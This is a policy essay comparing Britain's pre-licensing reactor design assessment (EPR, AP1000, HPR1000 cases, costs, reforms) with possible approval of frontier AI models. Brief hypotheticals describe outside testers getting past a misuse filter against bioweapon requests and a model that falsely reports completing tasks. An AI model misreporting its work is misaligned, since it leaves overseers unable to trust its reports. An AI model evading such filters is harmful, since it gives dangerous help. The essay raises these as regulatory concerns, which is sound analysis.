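# Pre-licensing design assessment of nuclear reactors as a model for approving frontier AI

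## Reactor design assessment and what an AI counterpart would approve

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is a voluntary process in which British regulators examine the design of a nuclear power station before or alongside an application to build it on a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the design's safety and security, while the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales assess its environmental impact. Once they accept a design, operators can build it on several sites without reopening the same engineering questions.

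Some people who work on AI policy want governments to approve frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, before anyone deploys them. Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is an appealing template because it reviews a design once, early, for many customers. Whether it fits AI depends first on what the regulator would be approving, and an AI model is harder to define than a reactor design, which is a definite set of documents.

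### Where the process came from

ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) traces GDA to the government's 2006 Energy Review. Experience with new stations had suggested that standardising the design and working out its safety arguments much earlier in the project would shorten the regulators' work and remove some of the uncertainty facing a future operator. There was also an engineering reason, since a designer can move a pipe cheaply on a drawing, but the same change is expensive once a factory has made the parts around it. The regulators began in 2007 with four designs, and the vendors of two withdrew them part-way through.

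The requesting party, usually the reactor vendor, first applies to the energy department, which controls entry to the assessment. Under the UK government's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022), revised in April 2026, it gives about three months' notice, submits details of its finances, staffing, security arrangements and programme, and hears back within three to four months. A minister then asks the regulators to begin. The regulators alone decide whether to start and continue the work, and ONR will not start until the requesting party has signed an agreement to cover ONR's costs.

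The vendor submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's principles describe it as "a logical and hierarchical set of documents that describes risk", in which a reader can trace each safety claim through the argument to the evidence. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the means to the operator, so the case has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A vendor whose documents satisfied a foreign regulator's detailed rules will usually have to write more to show this.

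### The three steps

ONR estimates that the three steps take about 12, 12 and 24 months, assuming the vendor submits complete documents on time.

Step 1, initiation, is preparation. The two sides agree the scope and timetable, ONR's specialists get to know the design, and the vendor lists the gaps between its existing documents and British expectations. ONR's *Step 1 GDA statement for the Rolls-Royce SMR*, a small modular reactor, records more than 200 meetings and other contacts and more than 40 submissions before the assessment itself began.

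In Step 2, the fundamental assessment, the regulators look for features that could bar the design from Britain. During this step, ONR and the vendor also set the first design reference point, the date when they freeze the list of documents that defines the design.

ONR carries out Step 3, the detailed assessment, by sampling. Its specialists choose parts of the safety case, trace them to the underlying calculations and test results, and widen the sample as they go. The final judgement therefore depends partly on inferring from the sample to the rest. Even a sound sample would be weak evidence about the rest if the vendor were careless, so ONR also inspects how the vendor writes, reviews and approves its documents.

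A full assessment normally covers 22 technical topics. These include the fuel and core, structural integrity, radiological protection and severe accidents, as well as human factors, fire safety, management and quality assurance, spent fuel, security and decommissioning. ONR holds a formal readiness review between steps and moves on only when the work on every topic is satisfactory, because a weakness in one, such as the control system, tends to undermine conclusions in another. Throughout the assessment, its specialists send the vendor questions, which are graded at three levels of seriousness.

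### What comes out, and how long it lasts

A vendor that completes all three steps with a full design can receive a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC), ONR's statement that the design can be built and operated safely and securely, subject to site-specific assessment and licensing. The DAC holds only within the generic site envelope, which is the range of conditions the vendor assumed, including earthquakes, extreme weather and surrounding population. The Environment Agency issues a parallel Statement of Design Acceptability.

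If ONR is largely satisfied but still has significant concerns that can be resolved, it can issue an interim DAC that lists them as GDA issues. The vendor needs a credible plan for closing each issue, and ONR will not consider permission for safety-related construction until all are closed. If ONR finds an unacceptable shortfall, it issues no DAC and publishes its reasons. An assessment that has a narrower scope or stops early ends in a GDA statement, which sets out what the regulators examined and what they would still need to see.

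Even with a full DAC, ONR attaches assessment findings, which the future site licensee must resolve during detailed design, construction or commissioning. These typically depend on the operator's choices, ground conditions at the site, or tests that nobody can run until the plant exists.

The output stays valid for up to ten years, the same interval at which British licensees must review the safety of their existing plants. If the design changes before then, or new information undermines the original judgement, ONR has to consider whether the output is still valid. A vendor that wants renewal must review its safety case again and may have to improve the design.

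### A confirmation is not a licence

No output of GDA has binding legal force. A company may apply for a site licence with a design that has never been through the process, and ONR and the environmental regulators acknowledged in a joint statement in May 2026 that some organisations are now doing so.

By law, an operator must hold a nuclear site licence before it installs a reactor. To get one, it has to show that the site is suitable and that its organisation can run a reactor there in compliance with the licence's 36 standard conditions. The licence puts the holder under strict obligations and, as ONR explains, gives the regulator specific powers over construction, commissioning and operation. The holder needs a separate consent before it starts pouring safety-related concrete, because ONR places hold points at stages where the risk changes significantly, and an operator may not pass one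 without permission. The operator also needs environmental permits and planning permission, as ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations* sets out.

A vendor will spend years and large sums on a document with no legal force because ONR undertakes not to reassess, at the site stage, the parts of the safety case it has already assessed, unless somebody changes them. Investors value this undertaking highly. The licensee is still legally responsible for the plant's safety, and ONR will test whether it understands the safety case it has bought.

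British regulators ask separately whether a reactor design is sound, whether a particular organisation is fit to run it at a particular site, and whether that organisation may take the next dangerous step now. They answer these questions at different times and in different documents. The separation matters for AI because people who talk about "approving a model" tend to treat the three questions as one.

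### The record so far

The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* lists the assessments up to TerraPower's. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that ministers directed the regulators in September 2026 to assess a further design, the Xe-100, but that timescales and resources had yet to be agreed.

| Design and vendor | Assessment began | Outcome or latest position |
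|---|---|---|
| UK EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007 | Interim acceptance December 2011, full acceptance December 2012 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | Interim acceptance December 2011, full acceptance March 2017 |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | January 2014 | Accepted December 2017 |
| UK HPR1000 (China General Nuclear, EDF and General Nuclear International) | January 2017 | Accepted January 2022 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | In Step 3 since July 2024 |
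| SMR-300 (Holtec) | October 2023 | Ended after Step 2, March 2026 |
| BWRX-300 (GE Vernova Hitachi) | January 2024 | Ended after Step 2, December 2025 |
| Natrium (TerraPower) | June 2026 | In Step 1 |
| Xe-100 (X-energy) | Awaiting start, September 2026 | Accepted into the process |

Four reactor designs have passed Britain's design assessment. The UK ABWR took less than four years, the EPR and the HPR1000 about five each, and the AP1000 nearly ten, including a pause of several years. Of these, only the EPR is under construction in Britain, at Hinkley Point in Somerset and Sizewell in Suffolk.

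The Rolls-Royce assessment has also been delayed. At the end of Step 1, ONR expected it to take 53 months and finish in August 2026. By July 2024, ONR expected it to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. It will miss that date too, because the Environment Agency must consult the public before it decides, and *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (Pynn, 2026) gives February 2027 as the start of the consultation, 58 months into the assessment. Rolls-Royce signed a contract in April 2026 to build the first of these reactors on Anglesey, before the regulators had reached a decision.

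Holtec and GE Vernova Hitachi asked for only two steps, and the regulators found no fundamental shortfall that would prevent either design from being deployed in Great Britain. Both designs were announced as having "completed" GDA, which a casual reader could take for acceptance. Neither has a DAC, and the Environment Agency makes its Step 2 conclusions subject to a detailed assessment that nobody has yet requested. An AI regulator that offered a partial review would have to expect developers to announce at launch that their models had "completed" the process.

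### Faster assessment from 2026

Ministers have said that five years is a long time even for a reactor. In February 2025 the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In its final report that November, the taskforce called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The government published its plans in March 2026 and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, also wrote to the heads of industry and the regulators, asking whether their risk managers had the skills and authority to make proportionate judgements about acceptable risk.

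The regulators announced their changes to GDA in May 2026 and now aim to assess a design within two years. ONR and its partners exclude Step 1 from that target because, they say, it involves no design assessment and depends heavily on how well prepared the vendor is. The target therefore cuts Steps 2 and 3 from an indicative 36 months to 24, in a process that was indicatively four years long including Step 1.

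Much of the saving has to come from the vendor's side. The regulators have found that assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and all the documents are ready on the first day, so they are tightening the entry criteria for Steps 2 and 3. A vendor that significantly changes its design partway through, or submits late or poor documents, will wait longer. The regulators will also rely more on the work of trusted counterparts abroad, which ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* presents as a way to reduce duplication. By spring 2027 they plan to replace the separate guidance on GDA and on early engagement (the advice designers can get before entering GDA) with a single framework, and they intend to issue one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable.

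The objection is that pressure for speed weakens regulation. A government that wants power stations built is setting the timetable, and it also controls which designs enter the process. Specialists with less time can sample fewer documents, accept more work from abroad on trust, or leave difficult questions for the licensee, all without anyone lowering a written standard. In its response to the chancellor, the Environment Agency called it "critical" to secure enough nuclear expertise to deliver the reforms alongside its existing duties, which suggests it has few staff to spare.

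The regulators reply that standards have not changed. ONR and its partners say the new framework will mainly change the structure of the process, its names and how designs move from one stage to the next. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, told ministers that the regulator could be more agile and still "unwavering on safety". No design has yet gone through under the two-year target, so there is no record to check these assurances against. A better argument for the regulators' position is that, whichever route a company takes, it must still supply information equivalent to a Step 3 assessment before ONR releases the hold point for safety-related construction. A hurried design review would therefore still be followed by a legally binding check. An AI scheme that copied the design review but left out the licence would lack that check.

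### How a frontier model comes into being

There is no single moment when the design of a frontier model is finished. Development starts with pretraining, in which software runs an enormous quantity of text, computer code and often images through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to make it better at predicting what comes next. A large model has many billions of these numbers, called weights, and together with the software that runs them, they determine how the model responds. Engineers cannot read the weights as they would a drawing, so most of what anyone knows about a model's behaviour comes from trying it out.

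After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant until it is trained further. In this later training, people or other models rate its answers, and the highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Developers also set tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The model acquires most of its habits of refusing, following instructions and working through long tasks at this stage. Developers can repeat the later training on the same pretrained network, so one pretraining run can lead to several different released models.

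Customers use a product that the developer builds around the weights. The developer adds system instructions, a text placed ahead of every request that sets the model's role and limits, and business customers usually add their own. The developer also connects tools that let the model search the web, run code, or act in somebody's email and files. As safeguards, it filters inputs and outputs, limits who has access, and monitors for misuse. Each of these can change in an afternoon without changing the weights. The same model poses different risks when it has a company's passwords than when it can only answer questions.

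A developer's staff use a new model for programming and research before its public release, sometimes for months. The developer can then release it through an app, through a paid API for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot later take back.

This sequence is hard to carry over to AI. ONR can assess a reactor that exists only on paper. An AI regulator can't assess much from the plans for a training run, because they allow a fair estimate of how well the network will predict text but a much poorer one of what the finished model will do. The regulator has to wait for a model that is at least partly trained. By then the model could be stolen, and the company may already be using it internally. A review that began only at release would therefore be late by nuclear standards.

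### Weights, product or developer

The weights are the simplest candidate for approval because they are a fixed file, and a digital fingerprint can show whether a company is running the same file that the regulator examined. But ONR's rules on scope suggest that a nuclear regulator would decline to assess them alone. ONR does not assess a control system apart from the plant around it, because it lacks the context for a balanced judgement and cannot qualify parts that may be used in many different applications. Weights are such a part, since a developer can sell the same file as two products, one with strict filters and one with hardly any. Approving the weights alone would make most sense where a developer plans to publish them, because anyone running them could then leave out the safeguards outside the file.

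A regulator could instead approve the complete product: weights, system instructions, tools and safeguards, for a stated range of users and uses. This is the closest match to a full plant design, and the range of users and uses would correspond to the generic site envelope. The safety case could make a testable claim, such as that the model, with specified filters and tools, gives no serious help to someone trying to make a weapon. But much of the product can change, because customers add their own instructions and tools, and some run many copies of a model together. ONR has met a similar problem in reactors made of several modules. It will assess a single module, but if the vendor leaves out interactions between modules that could matter for safety, it will issue only a GDA statement and no DAC. Tests of a single AI assistant would likewise provide little evidence about how a hundred of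 them would behave when sharing a task.

The third candidate is the developer. A regulator would examine how the company tests its models, secures the weights, controls internal use and decides on release, and would license it to operate under conditions. The nuclear parallel is the site licence, which requires organisational capability and includes hold points. This approval would remain valid when the model changes, which is a large advantage because models change so often, and it would also cover internal use. However, it would not establish that a particular model is safe, because a competent company can still train a dangerous one.

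A workable scheme might well need more than one of these, as the nuclear system does. Whichever it uses, three features of GDA look worth borrowing. First, the vendor pays for the review, which could give an AI regulator specialists it could not otherwise afford, at some risk to its independence. Second, the regulator grades its concerns, so a missing test report counts for less than a reason to refuse. Third, both sides freeze a design reference, so that it is clear exactly what the regulator accepted. The third feature suits AI least. ONR wants as few changes as possible after the freeze, and its acceptance lasts ten years, while an AI developer may replace its leading model within months and adjust the instructions, tools and filters around it in between.

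## The UK EPR: how a regulator grades its concerns

The UK EPR is a large pressurised water reactor that two French companies, EDF and Areva, submitted for assessment in Britain in 2007. The regulators accepted the design in December 2012. One of their most serious concerns was whether the computers that control the reactor and shut it down in an emergency could all fail together.

The process had four steps at the time. After a preparatory Step 1, the regulator examined the vendor's safety claims in Step 2, the arguments behind them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, did this work through its nuclear directorate, which became ONR in April 2011.

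### Queries, observations and issues

Under the current rules, a regulatory query is a request for clarification or more information and does not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall, and a regulatory issue identifies a serious one that could prevent acceptance. Both require the vendor to do new work, and each can contain several actions.

ONR may escalate a query to an observation or an issue if the vendor does not deal with it properly. It can also raise a serious shortfall at a higher grade from the start, so the grade reflects how much the problem matters.

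The vendor answers an observation or an issue with a resolution plan, which sets out the work, how long it will take and which parts of the safety case and design reference will need updating. ONR has to be satisfied that the plan covers the whole concern. The vendor may later reach an acceptable result by another route. The regulators publish the observations, issues and plans, and a confirmation when each matter is resolved.

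### Two computer systems with a common origin

A reactor's control systems run the plant in normal conditions. Its protection systems act when the plant goes outside normal limits, for example by shutting the reactor down. The UK EPR used software for both. A computer platform called Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, while a second, the Siemens SPPA-T2000, ran most of the ordinary controls and provided backup protection. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

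Software can contain errors that stay hidden for years and appear only in unusual circumstances. If two systems share an origin, they may share an error that lets one event disable both. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Looking back on its influence on the design, ONR (2024) said the original arrangement failed the principle of independence because the systems shared an origin and because they were complex and heavily connected to each other.

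HSE had already commented on these systems in its Step 2 report of March 2008. It outlined its concerns to the vendors at a meeting in Erlangen, Germany, in January 2009, and sent them a regulatory issue on 16 April. HSE warned in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009) that the matter "may, if not resolved, prevent the successful outcome of GDA". It had not previously raised a formal regulatory observation on control and instrumentation, so this concern went straight to the top grade.

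The inspectors objected that less important systems could send commands to the main protection system, whereas usual British practice allows information to flow only outwards from it. They also objected that the control room had no displays or manual controls in Class 1, the category for equipment with the most important safety role, and they did not believe the reliability figures.

Those figures are probabilities that a system will fail when called upon. EDF and Areva claimed one in 100,000 for the main protection system and one in 10,000 for the backup. Nuclear standards treated one in 10,000 as the lowest probability that could normally be claimed for a computer-based system, even one built to the highest class. The backup platform was in a lower class. HSE thought the claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

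Multiplied together, the two figures gave a one-in-a-billion chance that both systems would fail. The figure claimed for Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, was one in ten million for its most frequent faults, and that design paired a computer with a protection system that used no software. The EPR's vendors were claiming a probability a hundred times lower while relying on two computers.

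The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If a shared software error disabled both of them once in a million demands, the pair would fail at least that often, however reliable each system was otherwise. The vendors could not easily claim lower reliability either, because their own sensitivity study showed that doing so would raise the estimated risk from the plant close to, or beyond, the limits in HSE's safety principles.

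### The backup without software

HSE asked for a plan by 22 May 2009 and a full response by the end of August. Because the problem was complex, it would accept a conceptual solution by then if the vendors committed to producing the detailed design in Step 4. The issue contained 18 actions. In one, HSE asked the vendors to consider a hardware-based backup protection system, like the one planned for Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland. HSE did not order them to install it, but the Finnish example made it hard to argue that such a system was impracticable.

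In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly announced that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" (World Nuclear News, *Focus on EPR's systems*, 2009). The French plant at Flamanville was further advanced, so its designers duplicated some safety functions across the two existing computer systems instead.

For Britain, EDF and Areva agreed to add a non-computerised safety system. It would use simple electronics to perform a limited set of automatic functions, with four separate divisions and a rule that any two of the four could trigger action. Operators would also have manual controls wired directly to the switchgear. The vendors promised Class 1 displays and controls, and one-way communication out of the main protection system, with any exceptions to be justified individually. They also lowered their reliability claims, which HSE's *Step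 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* sets out:

| System | Original claim of failure on demand | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second computer platform (SPPA-T2000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | No such system | 1 in 1,000 |

The three revised figures still multiplied to one in a billion, but no computer now had to be more reliable than the accepted limit, and a software error could not disable the third system. The vendors still had to show that the systems were independent, but their case was now more believable.

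HSE closed the regulatory issue in November 2010. According to its letter, quoted in *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue* in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*, the vendors had addressed "the majority of the key actions", but some remained. Closing the issue therefore meant that the concern no longer threatened the whole assessment, although the vendors had not finished the design work behind their answer.

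### Accepted with 31 issues outstanding

ONR issued its interim acceptance on 14 December 2011. The annex to ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 GDA issues. They include dropped loads, the spent fuel pool and the lessons of the Fukushima accident that March. Six concern control and instrumentation.

Two of the six came directly from the 2009 concern. One was a request for design information on the new backup. The other covered the rest of the regulatory issue in nine actions. According to ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02*, the first action required the vendors to justify the independence of all three protection systems from one another. The vendors' plan for the nine actions was 41 pages long.

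Each GDA issue needed a credible resolution plan, which ONR defined as one with persuasive arguments that the proposed work would be enough to address the issue in good time. Inspectors reviewed drafts and asked for changes before agreeing that a plan was credible.

The vendors sent 24 documents about the backup. In ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), the inspectors judged that some information on response times was preliminary but sufficient. Nobody could complete the final safety case until a manufacturer had built the first unit and tested it in a factory, so that task passed to the future licensee.

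Another of the six issues concerned how to check the software that remained. British practice requires both evidence that a complex Class 1 system was developed well and independent checks on the finished product. EDF and Areva had relied mostly on the first. They doubted that the methods for independent checking were mature enough, so they ran pilot studies and then agreed to a programme of about 50,000 tests. The programme included statistical tests under representative operating conditions and mathematical analysis of the code. They also showed that they could translate the installed program back into its original language to look for differences.

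A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 1% chance of passing 46,000 independent tests without a failure, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the system fails less often than that. To give equally strong evidence of a failure rate below one in a billion, the vendor would need about 4.6 billion tests.

ONR closed the first GDA issue in March 2012 and the last on 7 December. For each issue, staff had to confirm in writing that they had received and reviewed everything promised, and a panel of colleagues then made the final decision. The full acceptance followed on 13 December. By then the vendors had made 82 changes to the design, which ONR believed had significantly strengthened the safety case.

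Some of the control-system work consisted of methods for the licensee to apply later. In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the lead inspector wrote that a lack of detailed information had limited the assessment, because nobody had yet done the detailed design, and recorded the gaps as assessment findings. Under the present rules, ONR uses assessment findings when the generic case is already sufficient, so it cannot use them to pass the licensee a matter that undermines the case.

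ONR still considers the backup worthwhile. It notes that a system without software resists cyberattack, a benefit that has grown since 2012. It also accepts that the changes took more effort than the vendors had estimated. ONR is not an impartial judge of its own decisions, but the Finnish and French regulators had found the same fault.

### Why the counts do not measure safety

The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design accepted in 2022, shows how many questions a regulator can raise. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) records 1,681 queries over five years. ONR raised 1,098 of them in Step 4, when more than 40 inspectors were sampling the detailed evidence. ONR also raised 56 observations and no regulatory issues. The vendor made 95 design modifications during the assessment, and ONR attached 243 assessment findings to the acceptance.

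The number of queries doesn't measure a design's safety. ONR asked more than 1,630 formal technical questions about the UK EPR, almost as many as about the HPR1000, yet the EPR had a regulatory issue over its control systems and 31 GDA issues, while the HPR1000 went straight to full acceptance. Most queries ask for an explanation. Their number depends on how clearly the vendor writes, how many inspectors are working, how much they sample and whether they put five questions in one letter or in five separate ones, so a poor submission that nobody examined closely would produce very few.

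The count of assessment findings is also a poor guide, because it is higher when a design is at an early stage. ONR described most of the EPR findings as matters it would have raised anyway once a site was chosen, and it considered the early warning a benefit of the process. Even the number of observations and issues is hard to interpret without reading them, because one entry may contain a single action and another 18.

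A concern's grade is informative, but only about a particular design. In September 2019 ONR questioned the independence of the HPR1000's control systems, as it had the EPR's. It raised the concern as an observation, in *Demonstration of independence between C&I systems* (2019), and gave the vendor about six weeks to agree a resolution plan. The same subject had threatened the EPR's acceptance, but ONR treated it as a potential shortfall for the HPR1000. An AI regulator should publish enough about each concern for outsiders to judge what a developer's claim of "no regulatory issues" means.

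### A hypothetical misuse safeguard

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell businesses access to a new frontier model. In its safety case, the developer claims that a filter stops almost everyone who seeks help with making a biological weapon. The filter is a smaller AI model that reads every request and answer. As evidence, the developer submits results from one set of 5,000 test requests, of which the filter missed five. A regulator using ONR's grades might proceed as follows.

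| Grade | What the regulator finds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The safety case leaves out who wrote the test requests and whether the tested filter is the one customers will get | The developer explains, and a good answer ends the matter |
| Observation | Every test was a single request in English, and nobody tried other languages or long conversations | The developer runs new tests under a published plan |
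| Issue | Outside testers repeatedly get past the filter and obtain useful help | The developer may not release the model until it resolves the problem |
| Assessment finding | The filter is adequate, but the business customer must decide which staff have access and who responds to alerts | The customer settles these points before it starts using the model |

The developer may reply that the model itself is a second barrier, because it refuses most dangerous requests. If the filter misses one request in 1,000 and the model answers one in 100, the combined figure appears to be one in 100,000. This argument has the same weakness as the EPR one, because if the developer trained both barriers on similar examples, a wording that gets past one may well get past the other. A regulator could reasonably raise an issue about that alone, before anyone had found a way past both.

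Interim acceptance is harder to copy. It worked for the EPR because construction had not begun and could not begin without ONR's permission. Unless the law gave the regulator a hold point at release, a developer with a finished model could release it the same day it received interim acceptance, and any open issues would be only advisory.

An AI developer can also leave fewer concerns for its customers to resolve than a reactor designer can. A nuclear licensee receives the design documents and has to understand them, whereas a business that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect the weights or retrain the filter. Assessment findings should be confined to what the business can control, which is its own staff, its data and the tools it connects. The developer should settle other questions, such as whether the filter works in Arabic, before release.

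### When no engineered change is available

In the EPR case, the vendors added a barrier that would work whatever the software error was. HSE did not have to find an actual error, and the vendors did not have to repair one. This is encouraging for AI, where the cause of a fault is often unknown. A developer can withdraw a model's access to a company's email, restrict a feature to customers whose identity it has checked, or require a person to approve each payment without understanding why the model misbehaves. An AI regulator could close some issues on the basis of such measures.

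But the reactor's backup had the unusually simple job of responding to a few physical measurements and bringing the plant to a known safe state, which plain electronics can do. A barrier against dangerous advice from an AI model has to judge what the advice means, so it is usually another trained model with unexplained errors of its own.

People who want to misuse a model also search for its weak points. The EPR's statistical tests relied on a realistic sample of the demands the plant would make on its protection system, but nobody can reliably sample what determined attackers will try next year. ONR recognises this difficulty in its security work and does not use numerical risk estimates for an "intelligent adversary". A failure rate of one in 1,000 for the hypothetical filter would describe only the test set and might be far too low once attackers began sharing methods that work.

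Faults in the model's own behaviour are even harder to resolve. Suppose it occasionally reports that it has completed a task when it has not. The developer can reduce the rate in tests with more training, but may be unable to tell whether the fault is gone or only less common in the situations tested. More training can also disturb other behaviour, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. A plan to retrain the model and test it again would fail ONR's standard for a credible resolution plan, because the developer could not make a persuasive case that the work would fix the fault.

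A regulator that applied that standard strictly might never accept a frontier model, because developers cannot fully explain the behaviour of any of them. A more practical rule would let the developer close an issue either by showing that it had repaired the fault or by limiting what the model could do so that the fault caused little harm. Limiting the model would often mean approving it for fewer uses than the developer wanted, and would help little if the model's weights were published.

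## The AP1000 in Britain: review paid for by the vendor

Westinghouse, an American reactor company, paid Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, £34.5 million to assess its AP1000 design between 2007 and 2017. The design passed, but nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain. If AI developers paid for their own reviews, they might gain some influence over the results. That risk depends on how the regulator collects and spends the money.

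### Ten years and no reactor

The AP1000 received interim acceptance in December 2011 with 51 GDA issues, against the EPR's 31. EDF and Areva closed theirs within a year, but Westinghouse paused the AP1000's assessment. According to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment*, work resumed only after Westinghouse's majority owner, Toshiba, bought a stake in NuGeneration (NuGen), which planned to build three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. ONR dates the restart to 2014 and World Nuclear News to January 2015. Either way, Westinghouse kept a nearly complete assessment on hold for about three years, until it had a likely customer.

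ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) records that closing the issues involved about 600 new documents, 500 questions and 1,020 meetings. ONR's staff spent almost 6,000 working days on this phase and did not formally close the first issue until October 2016. They closed the last on 21 March 2017, and Richard Savage, the chief nuclear inspector, confirmed the acceptance three days later.

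On 29 March, Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy protection after running into trouble with its AP1000 projects in the United States. The regulators announced the acceptance the next day. NuGen said it would carry on as usual, and Savage expected it to apply for a site licence later that year. Toshiba then looked for a buyer for NuGen and named the Korean utility Kepco as preferred bidder in December 2017, but withdrew that status the following August (World Nuclear News, *Toshiba decides to scrap Moorside project*). On 8 November, Dalton (2018) reported in *Toshiba Confirms Plans To Pull Out Of Moorside Nuclear Project* that Toshiba was winding NuGen up at a loss of 18.8 billion yen, about €143 million.

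The acceptance is valid until March 2027, according to the regulators' announcement, *Regulators give design acceptance to the AP1000® power station design*. ONR attached 708 assessment findings for the future British operator to resolve, but NuGen closed before it could resolve them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed its certification of the design in October 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026).

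### What the fee covers

Before the assessment begins, a vendor must sign an agreement that lets ONR recover all its costs from the first day of Step 1. The agreement also caps the vendor's liability. ONR wants the cap to be high enough to cover every step, but will accept an agreement for Step 1 alone while the two sides settle the scope.

The vendor also pays for outside help that ONR chooses. ONR hires contractors, some of them abroad, when it needs a particular skill, more staff or access to specialised computer codes. It may also commission confirmatory research, which gives its inspectors evidence that the vendor did not produce. In the last phase of the AP1000 assessment, ONR placed 14 contracts worth about £2.47 million and recovered the full amount from Westinghouse.

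ONR (2022) disclosed its costs for the four completed assessments in reply to a freedom of information request:

| Design | Steps 1 to 4 | Closing GDA issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | £23.5m | £7.5m | £31.0m |
| AP1000 | £23.0m | £11.5m | £34.5m |
| UK ABWR | £34.0m | None | £34.0m |
| UK HPR1000 | £41.9m | None | £41.9m |

These were still the latest figures in October 2025, when ONR answered a similar request in *GDA and licensing* (2025). They include the cost of contractors but leave out the environmental regulators' costs. ONR does not say whether it adjusted them for inflation, so the rise from the first two designs to the last may partly reflect higher prices.

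Closing the AP1000's open issues cost half as much as its first four steps. The closing phase cost an average of about £225,000 for each of the AP1000's 51 issues and £240,000 for each of the EPR's 31. Issues varied a lot in size, but the average would help a vendor decide whether to accept an interim result.

The table also excludes the vendor's own spending, which ONR warns will be "significantly higher" than its charges. For the AP1000, Westinghouse had to supply the 3,300 documents that ONR assessed and answer 2,003 questions. ONR holds no figures for what vendors spend, so nobody can calculate the full cost of an assessment from its records.

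Westinghouse had paid for ONR's assessment, so taxpayers did not have to cover the bill when Moorside collapsed. But the assessment took 29,000 working days, or about 130 years of one person's work at 220 days a year, which ONR's staff could have spent examining other plants. Charging a vendor deters frivolous applications but doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the reactor.

### Paying for a review without buying the result

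A company can pay for a review without controlling it. ONR bases the charge on its costs, so the vendor cannot offer more for a favourable assessment. ONR picks the inspectors and contractors, and its own staff make every regulatory decision. The vendor must pay whether the design passes or fails, and ONR tells applicants that completing the process does not guarantee a particular output.

ONR also kept the final decision on the AP1000 away from the inspectors who had dealt with Westinghouse every day. Each inspector had to present the case for closing an issue to a panel of managers, who challenged it. Once all the issues were closed, the panel, overseen by ONR's independent assurance staff, decided to accept the design. A board under a deputy chief inspector ratified the decision before it went to Savage. A vendor that dislikes a decision can take a complaint as far as the chief nuclear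 inspector and then ask for a formal review, but the review covers only how ONR reached the decision.

These rules limit influence over a single decision better than dependence over many years. GDA is voluntary, so a vendor can stop paying by leaving, and a regulator that has recruited staff for new reactors has a reason to keep vendors in the process. The regulator and the vendor can also grow close. In his foreword to the AP1000 summary, Savage praised the two sides for working "collaboratively in an enabling manner to achieve a shared outcome". An inspector who sees acceptance as a shared outcome may find it harder to reject a design.

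None of the four completed assessments ended in refusal. The regulators may be reluctant to refuse vendors that pay for the review. It could also be because vendors can withdraw before the decision, as two did in the first round, and those that stay can change their designs until the regulators are satisfied. Westinghouse did have to wait for acceptance until ONR had closed all 51 issues. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

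Charging for time also has a drawback, because every extra question adds to the bill. ONR only recovers its costs, so it makes no profit from a slow assessment, but it also gains nothing by finishing early. Politicians usually respond by setting the regulator a deadline, as the United States did for drug reviews.

### Evidence from drug approvals

Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then allowed it to charge drug companies substantial fees. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline, which by 2008 was ten months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. That year, fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs.

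*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The study counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received the FDA's strongest warning label or left the market. In the original results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

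The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records also had gaps. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005 as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or roughly 13 and 11 drugs. The gap remained after the correction, but with so few cases, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the percentages a good deal.

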